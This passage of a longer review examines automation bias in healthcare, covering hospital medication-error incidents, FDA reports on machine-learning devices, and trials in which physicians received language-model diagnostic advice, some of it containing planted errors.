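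Goddard's (2012) doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, measured trust in this kind of experiment by having participants rate it, then compared how often those with high and low ratings changed their decisions. If the Australian students had given similar ratings before each case, the study could have tested directly whether those who trusted the software more also checked less.

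The Australian students had only one task in most cases. Partly because of the 1993 flight simulation, many researchers believed that automation bias occurs only when several tasks compete for attention. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the evidence and found automation bias in single tasks too. These were typically diagnostic tasks with high "verification complexity", meaning it was hard to check whether the automation was right.

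Checking a prescription takes more work than glancing at a gauge. The student has to open an entry, find the relevant warning and relate it to the patient's other drugs and conditions. False alerts can be especially hard to check, because the student has to confirm that the entry contains no such warning. This may be one reason so many students opened the right entry and still withheld the safe medicine.

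Students who used the reference spent about 34% of their time on it in short cases, which had three medicines, but only 20% in long cases, which had eight. Applying these percentages to the median time per case gives, very roughly, 55 seconds of reading in short cases and 63 seconds in long ones. Students therefore read much less about each medicine when they had more of them to check, although their error rates with faulty software did not rise.

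Lyell and Coiera caution that the studies in their review measured automation bias in very different ways, and that few tested it statistically against a group without automation. They propose reducing the mental effort that decisions require. People can put little effort into checking precisely because it requires a lot, so this proposal is compatible with the finding that students who made omission errors experienced less load. Easier checking could then help even if people are not overloaded. It would also make it more reasonable to expect them to follow an instruction to check. The students' software made checking easier only when it raised an alert, so it did not help them find the dangers it had missed.

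## Hospital incidents and medical device reports

The students in the prescribing experiment worked alone, but an order in a hospital usually passes from a doctor to a pharmacist and then to a nurse. Each has software that might catch a mistake and can also assume that somebody else has already caught it.

### The antibiotic overdose in San Francisco

In 2013, staff at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) children's hospital gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ tablets of the common antibiotic Septra instead of one. He had a rare genetic disease and had come in for a routine colonoscopy. Robert Wachter, who headed UCSF's division of hospital medicine, attended the hospital's analysis of the causes and wrote about the case in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

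Salber, in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, traces the overdose to a unit of measurement. The pharmacist had asked the resident physician to change her order to 160 mg, the amount in one tablet. She typed 160, meaning the total dose. But the software kept the unit from her first order, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and so recorded a dose of 160 mg, or one tablet, for every kilogram the boy weighed.

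The hospital's record system, made by Epic, had alerts to catch such errors. The physician reconfirmed the order and the pharmacist processed it despite these alerts, according to *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015), a report of a talk by Wachter. Clinicians often overrode alerts because there were so many, and the system could not distinguish a serious error from a trivial one. *Alert Fatigue* (PSNet, 2019), a primer on a patient-safety website funded by the US government, reports that colleagues had advised the physician to "just ignore the alerts".

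A robot then filled the order and supplied the tablets in sealed, bar-coded packets. A pharmacist counting them out by hand might have noticed how many there were.

The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) describes a nurse who had worked at her hospital for ten months and was covering an unfamiliar ward. A boy's dose seemed large to her, and she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead, she scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the scan confirmed that the intended dose was 39 tablets. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, then gave him the tablets. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

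The physician and the pharmacist relied too little on correct warnings, whereas the nurse relied too much on a confirmation. Accounts of the case tend to blur this difference. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) says that the record system indicated to everyone involved that the dose was right, which fits the nurse's scan. The article later says that safeguards flagged the dose each time and a human decided to keep it, which fits the alerts to the physician and pharmacist.

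The overdose would probably not have reached the ward if either the physician or the pharmacist had acted on the alerts, which supports the instruction explanation. But the physician had just corrected the order at the pharmacist's request and typed the right number, so both had reason to think they had dealt with the problem. According to Wachter, as Seegert reports, they saw the number they expected and missed the unit.

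It is harder to say that the nurse neglected an instruction, because she scanned the tablets as a barcode system requires. The scan could only compare the tablets with the order, which was wrong, so it was not an independent check.

Wachter attributes her decision to over-trust. He told The World that people defer to technology because they have become used to it being right more often than they are. He has since raised similar concerns about AI in an interview with Stanford Medicine, including how to keep people engaged when machines are right most of the time.

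The nurse's own account partly supports Wachter, since she had doubts but went ahead after the scan. However, she gave it after the overdose, and it also mentions that her supervisor was busy. Wachter himself mentioned that some staff fear looking incompetent if they question an order. She may also have trusted the physician and the pharmacist, who had both approved the dose, more than the computer. One of Wachter's remedies is a "stop the line" culture, in which staff can halt a procedure they doubt without being penalised. This would help a nurse who is reluctant to ask, whether or not she trusts the software.

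### Why clinicians override alerts

Clinicians ignore safety notifications between 49% and 96% of the time, Shobha Phansalkar of Harvard Medical School told KFF Health News. KevinMD (2009), a physician's blog, cites a study in which doctors overrode 91% of drug interaction alerts and 77% of allergy alerts.

These rates can be appropriate, because PSNet says that the vast majority of alerts from ordering systems are clinically inconsequential, so clinicians should ignore most of them. A clinician writing on KevinMD gets interaction warnings when he renews medicines that patients have taken safely for years. In a study of primary care clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, clinicians received more than 100 alerts a day. Busy people become desensitised to so many warnings and begin to miss the important ones too, which is known as alert fatigue.

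Careful and careless clinicians can have the same override rate. Suppose a doctor receives 100 alerts and five of them matter. If she judges every alert correctly, she will override 95. If she accepts five at random without reading any, she will also override 95, but will usually miss all five that matter. To distinguish the two cases, someone has to review the overrides and decide which were justified.

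Researchers reviewed all the antibiotic prescriptions in a hospital system for which prescribers had overridden an alert. According to PSNet's summary, these prescriptions were associated with dosing errors, and in many cases an overdose reached the patient and caused symptoms. The researchers also used the data to remove some useless alerts. Their findings suggest that some overrides were harmful and others were justified.

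The earlier formula for when a check is worthwhile helps to distinguish overriding an alert from failing to read it. Reading a dose alert takes seconds and an overdose can kill, so reading is worthwhile even if only one alert in several hundred matters, and dismissing dose alerts unread is hard to defend. But after hundreds of false alerts, clinicians come to expect the next one to be false instead of weighing each one afresh. By the end of a shift, most people may be unable to follow an instruction to read every alert as if it were the first.

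*10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (CRICO, 2011) describes a fatal case that fits the instruction explanation better than the San Francisco overdose does. A patient took 0.0625 mg of digoxin, a heart drug, each day. When she moved to a rehabilitation facility, the transfer list gave the dose as 0.625 mg, which the admitting resident correctly converted to 625 micrograms. The pharmacist received a warning that the dose exceeded the daily maximum. Hospital policy required the pharmacist to call the physician to verify the dose, but the pharmacist overrode the warning without calling. A call might well have prevented the death. It is unclear why the pharmacist didn't make one, though alert fatigue is one possible reason.

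Kettering Health, a US hospital group, reached a similar conclusion after investigating several episodes of serious harm from medication errors. It listed bypassing Epic's alerts among the contributing practices, along with verbal orders that violated its policies. PSNet also cites a 2011 *Boston Globe* investigation that attributed more than 200 deaths over five years to unheeded alarms from patient monitors.

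PSNet recommends removing inconsequential alerts, ranking the rest by severity and interrupting clinicians only for the severe ones. Developers have been reluctant to remove alerts because they fear liability if a patient is harmed and no alert appeared. Adding alerts can therefore reduce a developer's legal risk while making the other alerts less effective.

Another approach is to make an alert harder to dismiss by reflex. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes software for prescribing to children. If a prescriber enters a dose outside the permitted range, she has to retype it before the order can proceed. The designers chose this over asking for a reason because a prescriber can have a good reason to exceed the range and still mistype the dose. In the San Francisco case, retyping "160" would have had the physician confirm the number she intended, but retyping the total,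 more than 6,000 mg, would have given her a much better chance of noticing the error.

### Nurses who noticed and went ahead

Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP Canada* (2016) describes another nurse who, like the one in San Francisco, doubted a dose and then accepted a computer's confirmation. A physician who rarely ordered insulin was copying a patient's medicines from earlier records. The records listed "U-100" insulin, which is a concentration, and he mistook it for a dose of 100 units. The pharmacy software had no dose limits for insulin. The amount surprised the nurse, but her barcode scan and the electronic record both indicated that the patient, drug and dose were correct, so she gave the injection.

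She still felt uneasy and went back to the patient's records, which showed that his usual dose was 10 units. She measured his blood sugar and gave him glucose in time to prevent serious harm. The record of his usual dose was therefore available before the injection, and she found it as soon as she looked. An instruction to look up any surprising dose before giving it could have prevented the error, if she had followed it.

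Patient Safety Solutions blames a tendency to believe that technology is always correct, and says that in the past a nurse would have checked first. This explanation is plausible but hard to test with one case. Nurses also gave wrong doses before hospitals had barcodes, and this nurse evidently did not trust the computer completely, since she went back.

In a Canadian incident, the nurse had the correct information in front of her. An elderly patient came into hospital with new seizures, and the doctor handwrote an order for 300 mg of Dilantin, the brand name of the anti-seizure drug phenytoin. A pharmacy worker who was fairly new to the area typed "DIL" into the computer, was interrupted, and then returned and ordered 300 mg of diltiazem, a drug for high blood pressure and heart conditions.

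On the ward, meanwhile, a nurse had correctly copied the order onto the medication record, and a nurse had checked and cosigned it. That evening, another nurse saw that the display on the automated dispensing cabinet did not match the record. PSQH reports that she accepted the display as correct and gave the diltiazem. By the next morning the patient had very low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat, and staff discovered the error.

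*Understanding Human Over-reliance on Technology* (2016), from the medication safety organisation ISMP Canada, uses this incident to introduce automation bias and complacency. PSQH attributes both the pharmacy worker's error and the nurse's to automation bias. The pharmacy error is a doubtful example of automation bias because the computer had not recommended diltiazem, and choosing the wrong item from a list after an interruption is an ordinary slip, which Patient Safety Solutions compares to a misplaced mouse click.

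The nurse's error fits the definition much better. She knew of the contrary evidence and set it aside, so this looks like strong automation bias, which is rare in the experiments. Over-trust explains the error if she thought the display was more reliable than handwriting. But she may instead have assumed that the doctor had changed the order since the handwritten copy was made, a reasonable guess that she should have confirmed.

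ISMP Canada's list of causes extends beyond trust. It includes the belief that automated aids analyse information better than people do, but also a preference for the option that takes the least mental effort and a tendency to shed responsibility when a machine performs the same function. ISMP Canada recommends comparing the cabinet's display with the medication record, but the nurse had already done this and found the discrepancy. It also recommends a standard way to resolve discrepancies, which would have helped her more.

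### Failures between systems

In each case so far, someone could have stopped the error using information available to them. Wears, Cook and Perry analysed a hospital automation failure that arose from interactions between separately designed components. Such failures are hard to blame on one user's trust or disobedience, because users seldom see how the components affect one another.

ISMP Canada (2019) reports a medication error that resulted from a communication gap between electronic systems. Some hospitals use separate systems for ordering, dispensing and recording drugs, so staff have to transfer information between them. Even an integrated system may update some fields only during a daily back-up and display outdated medication data until then. A nurse who checks the record as instructed can therefore read an order that is no longer current.

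Interactions can also disable a warning. Epic's *Field Safety Notice* (2024) told hospitals that, after a particular series of changes, a clinician could sign a weight-based order without the software having calculated a dose. The nurse giving the drug would then get no dose warnings for that order. A nurse would normally take the absence of a warning to mean that the dose had passed the check, but in this case no check had taken place. She might make an omission error even if the software's past performance justified her trust in it.

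Data errors can spread in the same way. In a case on PSNet, a clinic's record listed a 17-month-old's weight as 25 kg, and the software used that weight to calculate prescriptions at about twice the proper dose. The child's mother noticed the error and called. The commentators blame automation complacency and suggest that a clinician who had to write out the weight might have realised that it could not be the toddler's. They add "Perhaps so," and the evidence does not support much more confidence than that.

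### Reports on devices that use machine learning

Detailed cases like these are known because someone chose to investigate them. Collections of incident reports cover more events in less detail. In the first half of 2016, Pennsylvania hospitals and other facilities submitted 889 medication-error reports that listed health information technology as a contributing factor (Lawes and Grissinger, *Medication Errors Attributed to Health Information Technology*). The most common types were missed doses, wrong doses and extra doses. A listed factor may have caused the error or only been present when it happened.

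In 2023, the Australian group behind the prescribing experiment published an analysis of 266 reports to the FDA, the US regulator, about medical devices that use machine learning. The reports dated from January 2015 to October 2021 and concerned 25 devices, including scanners, heart monitors and software that plans radiotherapy. The researchers classified each event as a problem mainly with the device or mainly with its use.

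| Main problem | Reports | Reports in which a patient came to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Device | 248 (93%) | 33 (13%) |
| Use | 18 (7%) | 10 (56%) |

Use problems were therefore about four times as likely to involve harm (relative risk 4.2, 95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7).

Neither percentage measures how often people rely too much on these devices. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the reports, mostly about mechanical faults such as parts that moved without a command. Use problems could make up as much as 22% of the remaining reports. The researchers also gave each event only one main cause. If an algorithm missed a disease and a doctor accepted the result without checking, the researchers could have counted the event as a device problem, even though the doctor had made an omission error.

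The higher rate of harm may partly reflect the reporting rules. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that could contribute to an injury even if nobody was hurt. They do not have to report a harmless user mistake with a device that worked properly, so the use problems that reach the database are more likely to be those that caused harm.

Eleven of the 18 use problems were mistakes in operating a device, such as wrong settings or a badly positioned patient. One user, planning radiotherapy from home on a laptop with a small screen, accidentally moved the target area with a click. Nobody noticed when the plan was reviewed and approved, and the patient received radiation in the wrong place. Trust had nothing to do with the click, but whoever approved the plan may have trusted the software or a colleague too much, or may simply have missed the change.

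The researchers classified the other seven as contraindicated use, meaning use the device's instructions ruled out. Six involved a consumer heart monitor that detects irregular rhythms but not heart attacks. In five of these, users received a result of "normal sinus rhythm" while having a heart attack. The result may have been correct, because the heart's rhythm can be normal during a heart attack. In the sixth, someone bought the monitor and later discovered that it was unsuitable for people with pacemakers.

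The manufacturer attributed the five heart-attack cases to use error because the device was labelled as unable to detect heart attacks. The users did use it for a purpose that the instructions excluded, but over-trust could also apply because they expected more of the device than it could do. However, only one of the five definitely delayed seeking care because of the result. Two did not delay, including one who called an ambulance two minutes later, so "use error" includes people who didn't rely on the reassuring result. To follow the labelling, someone with chest pain would also need to know the difference between an abnormal rhythm and a blocked artery.

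In the seventh case, by contrast, a user gave the insulin that dosing software recommended but not the carbohydrate that was supposed to go with it, and the patient's blood sugar fell too low. The user followed only half of the advice, so it is hard to say they trusted the software too much.

Manufacturers wrote 241 of the 266 reports, 14 were voluntary, and hospitals and other facilities submitted the remaining 11. The researchers could not verify the reports independently or establish root causes. A manufacturer has a legal and commercial interest in whether the device or the user is blamed, and some reports described the device as having worked as designed and the user as being at fault. A device can work as designed and still be easy to misuse. Finding out whether the user's conduct caused the harm would require testing whether other people make the same mistake with the device, and whether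 clearer instructions or a different design prevent it.

The reports also don't show how often people used the devices without incident, and they under-represent errors that someone caught. Only 11 described near misses, including cases where users recognised that a calculated dose of insulin or radiation was too high and stopped it. Clinicians who catch such errors may see no reason to report them.

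## Physicians advised by language models

In a trial, unlike in a collection of incident reports, researchers know when the aid was wrong, so they can count both the errors that clinicians caught and those that got through. Several teams have recently run such trials with large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. These models explain their diagnoses in fluent prose, and their wrong answers can sound as plausible as their right ones. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* calls this a "fluency trap", but Sánchez found no study that had directly tested whether fluent text makes automation bias more likely.

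### Trained physicians and planted errors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues ran the main trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

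Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional diagnostic resources and, if they wished, consult a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each case. Half of them received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, calls these errors "subtle yet clinically significant" and says that trained doctors should be able to identify them. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

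Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The main score covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

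The two scores are less independent than they look. The original plan, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave two points for the best top diagnosis, the same as for a completely correct next step. A later version of the university's registry entry gives 18 points for the best top diagnosis and at most one for each of the other items, so the reasoning score mostly reflects whether the physician chose the right diagnosis.

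The averages also cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors did not lower scores in the other three, the reasoning score must have fallen by about 28 points in the cases with errors. The drop was presumably larger among physicians who read the advice, since about 30% of participants did not consult it.

Every physician in the trial could use ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether those with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did compare performance with a baseline. Wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy significantly below the baseline, while correct advice increased the probability of an accurate decision "by a factor of ten". A probability can only rise tenfold if it starts at 10% or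 less, so this is probably an odds ratio. From a baseline of 50%, multiplying the odds by ten gives a probability of about 91%. The review describes the aid only as AI support, so it may not have been a language model.

### Training as a remedy

The physicians in the Lahore trial had spent 20 hours learning about language models, including how to evaluate their output, yet wrong advice still lowered their scores considerably. This is evidence against the explanation that physicians follow wrong advice mainly because nobody has taught them that language models make mistakes.

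The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have followed more of the errors. A companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, randomised 60 physicians, all trained in AI, so it cannot isolate the effect of training either. In Skitka's flight simulation, which did have a comparison group, similar teaching reduced commission errors.

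A course on evaluating output also differs from a rule to check every recommendation. The trial's outcomes were diagnostic scores, which do not show how many physicians checked a flawed recommendation against another source. Those who checked may have caught nearly all the errors, as expected under the instruction explanation, or they may have read the contrary evidence and followed ChatGPT anyway.

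*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested adding accuracy cues to training. Seventy-two trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating averaged the output of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

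The traffic light is a live warning that indicates which advice is doubtful, unlike a general reminder to be careful. That may be why it helped people who had already had the general training. But the higher scores don't show that these physicians checked more. A physician who rejected whatever the light marked as doubtful would also have scored higher, and she would have been relying on a second aid, the light, to decide when to rely on the language model. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure.

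### Agreeing with a suggestion nobody saw

A physician whose diagnosis matches a model's wrong suggestion may have reached it on her own. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often this happens.

Thirteen family physicians from the Madrid region each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a voice version of GPT-4o. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, a diagnostic assistant followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. In the other 120, the assistant still produced suggestions, but the physician did not see them. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and drew on more than 1,000 clinical guidelines.

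Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, they included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The measure of over-reliance was how often a physician's first diagnosis matched the assistant's suggestion when that suggestion was wrong. This happened in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when physicians could see the suggestion, but also in 19 of 47 (40%) when they could not.

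Physicians agreed with the assistant's mistakes more than half the time, but much of that agreement probably came from difficult cases that the physicians and the model got wrong in the same way. The difference between the two groups is a better estimate of over-reliance than the agreement rate alone. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8 points, so the study is compatible with substantial over-reliance and with none.

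Seeing the suggestion also increased agreement when it was right. If it was right in all the remaining consultations, physicians matched it in 73 of 89 (82%) when they could see it and 47 of 73 (64%) when they could not. The increase was therefore about the same whether the suggestion was right or wrong, as one would expect if the physicians could not tell good advice from bad. The numbers are small enough that this similarity could be a coincidence.

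These physicians could check the assistant's suggestions only by questioning the patient further or asking for a basic examination, because the researchers had told them not to use outside diagnostic aids. Consultations lasted about six minutes with the assistant and five and a half without it. The researchers had chosen difficult cases, which gave the assistant more opportunity to help. In the easiest quarter of cases, physicians were 7.7 points less accurate with it. However, the researchers defined the easiest cases by how well physicians had done without the assistant, so chance could account for some of that decline. At least one of the researchers was affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, but the physicians who judged the diagnoses did not know which consultations had displayed the assistant's suggestions.

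### How the model presents its advice

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether the format of a language model's advice affects how well physicians use it. They asked 101 radiologists in the United States to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without a language model. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

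| Format of advice | Change in accuracy compared with no advice | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | +5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | +2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. The figures for the list refer to its top diagnosis. Only the improvement with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

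Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists recognise when it was wrong. Their figures support this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with a list of five possible diagnoses. Radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a single unexplained diagnosis. The list may have been especially harmful. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that it looks complete, so physicians stop considering diagnoses not on it.

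The comparison between formats is rough, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each. Its single diagnosis was wrong in 5 of the 20 cases, the top item on its list in 7, and its step-by-step answer in 4. Radiologists might have got some of those cases wrong anyway, and the adherence figures, unlike those in the Madrid study, do not subtract such errors. Better advice could also explain some of the gain from step-by-step reasoning. The gain remained after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but they found no significant effect when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

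Radiologists rated the advice about equally helpful in each format and had no time limit, so neither a more favourable opinion of GPT-4 nor a lack of time obviously explains why those with the list adopted so many of its errors. However, helpfulness ratings do not measure trust, and radiologists may have found the list helpful for the cases it got right.

### When deferring is sensible

Spitzer and colleagues also report that GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of their groups of radiologists. A physician who works with such a model may do better overall by following its advice, even though this will sometimes lead her to make an error.

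Suppose a physician makes the right diagnosis 75% of the time, a model is right 90% of the time, and she cannot tell its good advice from its bad. If she defers to it in a proportion *d* of cases, her accuracy is

0.75 × (1 − *d*) + 0.90 × *d* = 0.75 + 0.15*d*.

This is highest when *d* is 1, so her best policy is always to defer. Over 1,000 patients she would then make 100 errors instead of 250.

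She would follow the model's wrong advice in all 100 of those errors. If her own mistakes are unrelated to the model's, she would have diagnosed 75 of these patients correctly by herself, but the model would correct her diagnosis for 225 others. She could behave this way while knowing exactly how accurate the model is. A researcher who examined only the cases in which the model was wrong would see her accuracy fall from 75% to zero and might attribute this to over-trust.

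Planting more errors makes deferring a bad policy. If the model is right only half the time, the formula becomes 0.75 − 0.25*d*, and she should never defer. In the Lahore trial, advice for half the cases contained planted errors, but the researchers had mixed the cases to keep participants from detecting a pattern. Physicians could reasonably expect ChatGPT's usual accuracy, but the experiment had made that expectation false, as the prescribing experiment had.

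If the Lahore physicians given flawed advice did as well as the other group on the three unaltered cases, they scored about 62% for the top diagnosis on the flawed cases. To score that high, they must have rejected or never read much of the wrong advice.

The policy of always deferring also assumes that the physician cannot check the model's diagnosis. If she makes her own diagnosis before reading the model's, a disagreement gives her a reason to look further. In the example, their diagnoses would differ for 300 to 325 of the 1,000 patients, depending on how often they make the same mistake when both are wrong. The model would be wrong in 25% to 31% of those disagreements, compared with 10% of all cases. She could find at least 75 of the model's 100 errors by checking only the disagreements against a reliable source. By the earlier formula, these checks would usually be worthwhile for a serious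 illness.

In practice, she would probably find fewer. The Madrid physicians often made the same mistake that was in a suggestion they had not seen, and when that happens there is no disagreement to investigate.

### A chatbot in busy clinics

One large trial with real patients found no sign that physicians were adopting a model's text. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied PreA, a chatbot running on a model they call GPT-4.0 mini, at two hospitals in western China. Before seeing a specialist, patients told the chatbot about their symptoms, and it wrote a report with their history, preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use the chatbot alone, use it with help from staff or not use it. The 111 specialists saw the reports just before the consultations.

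If specialists had adopted text from the chatbot, their notes on patients who used it should have differed from their notes on other patients. Tao and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell the two sets of notes apart, and it did little better than guessing (an F1 score of 0.57, where 1 is perfect). They also found no significant differences in the notes on history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They call the result "compelling evidence against the direct adoption" of the chatbot's content.

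It is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence about what specialists did when the chatbot was wrong, because the researchers planted no errors, and a few adopted mistakes among hundreds of notes would hardly change the overall pattern. Copying would also be hard to detect when the specialist would have written the same thing anyway. A separate comparison found that the chatbot's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's in 66.7% of cases. They clearly disagreed about history, diagnoses or tests in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, and in the rest the specialist had left that part of the notes blank.

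The suggestions probably had some influence. Seventy-two of the specialists said the chatbot was useful for their decisions, and 63 of those named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features.

The specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report and then about three minutes with the patient. The Lahore physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and could consult other resources, so lack of time does not easily explain why the planted errors affected them. But they had only a written case, and their mistakes would harm nobody. The specialists were treating real patients in their own field and could ask them about anything in the report that seemed odd.

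These differences in task and stakes might explain why one trial found automation bias and the other found no sign of copying, but the difference in measures could explain it equally well. The Lahore researchers knew which advice was wrong and scored the answers to those cases, while Tao and colleagues looked for a general change in what physicians wrote. Even if the specialists had followed wrong advice as often as the Lahore physicians did, their notes could still have shown no general change if the chatbot was seldom wrong.

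### Trust and checking in these trials

A physician may follow wrong advice because she overrates the model, because she judges its accuracy correctly and defers to it, or because she doubts it but does not think checking is worth the time. The trials recorded little about how accurate physicians expected the model to be or whether they checked its advice.

| Trial | Model giving the advice | Opinion of the aid | Use of the advice |
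|---|---|---|---|
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | ChatGPT-4o | Not an outcome | Whether participants consulted it |
| Qazi and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.1 | Not a main outcome | Inferred from diagnostic scores |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Usefulness and satisfaction | Agreement with right and wrong suggestions |
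| Spitzer and colleagues | GPT-4 | Helpfulness | Agreement with right and wrong diagnoses |
| Tao and colleagues | GPT-4.0 mini | Usefulness | Reading time and similarity of notes |

None of these measures captures trust directly. Physicians in Madrid rated the assistant's usefulness at 4.4 out of 5, but only after finishing all their cases, and a physician can find a tool useful while expecting it to be wrong fairly often. The measures also do not show whether physicians checked a recommendation against an independent source or followed an instruction to do so. Consulting ChatGPT is a step towards relying on it, and the time a specialist spends reading a report does not show whether she verified anything in it.

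The Lahore study could have logged which other resources the physicians opened, as the prescribing experiment did, and asked them to estimate ChatGPT's accuracy before each case. Together, these records would have shown whether the physicians who followed the planted errors had overrated ChatGPT, failed to check its advice, or looked at the evidence and followed the advice anyway.
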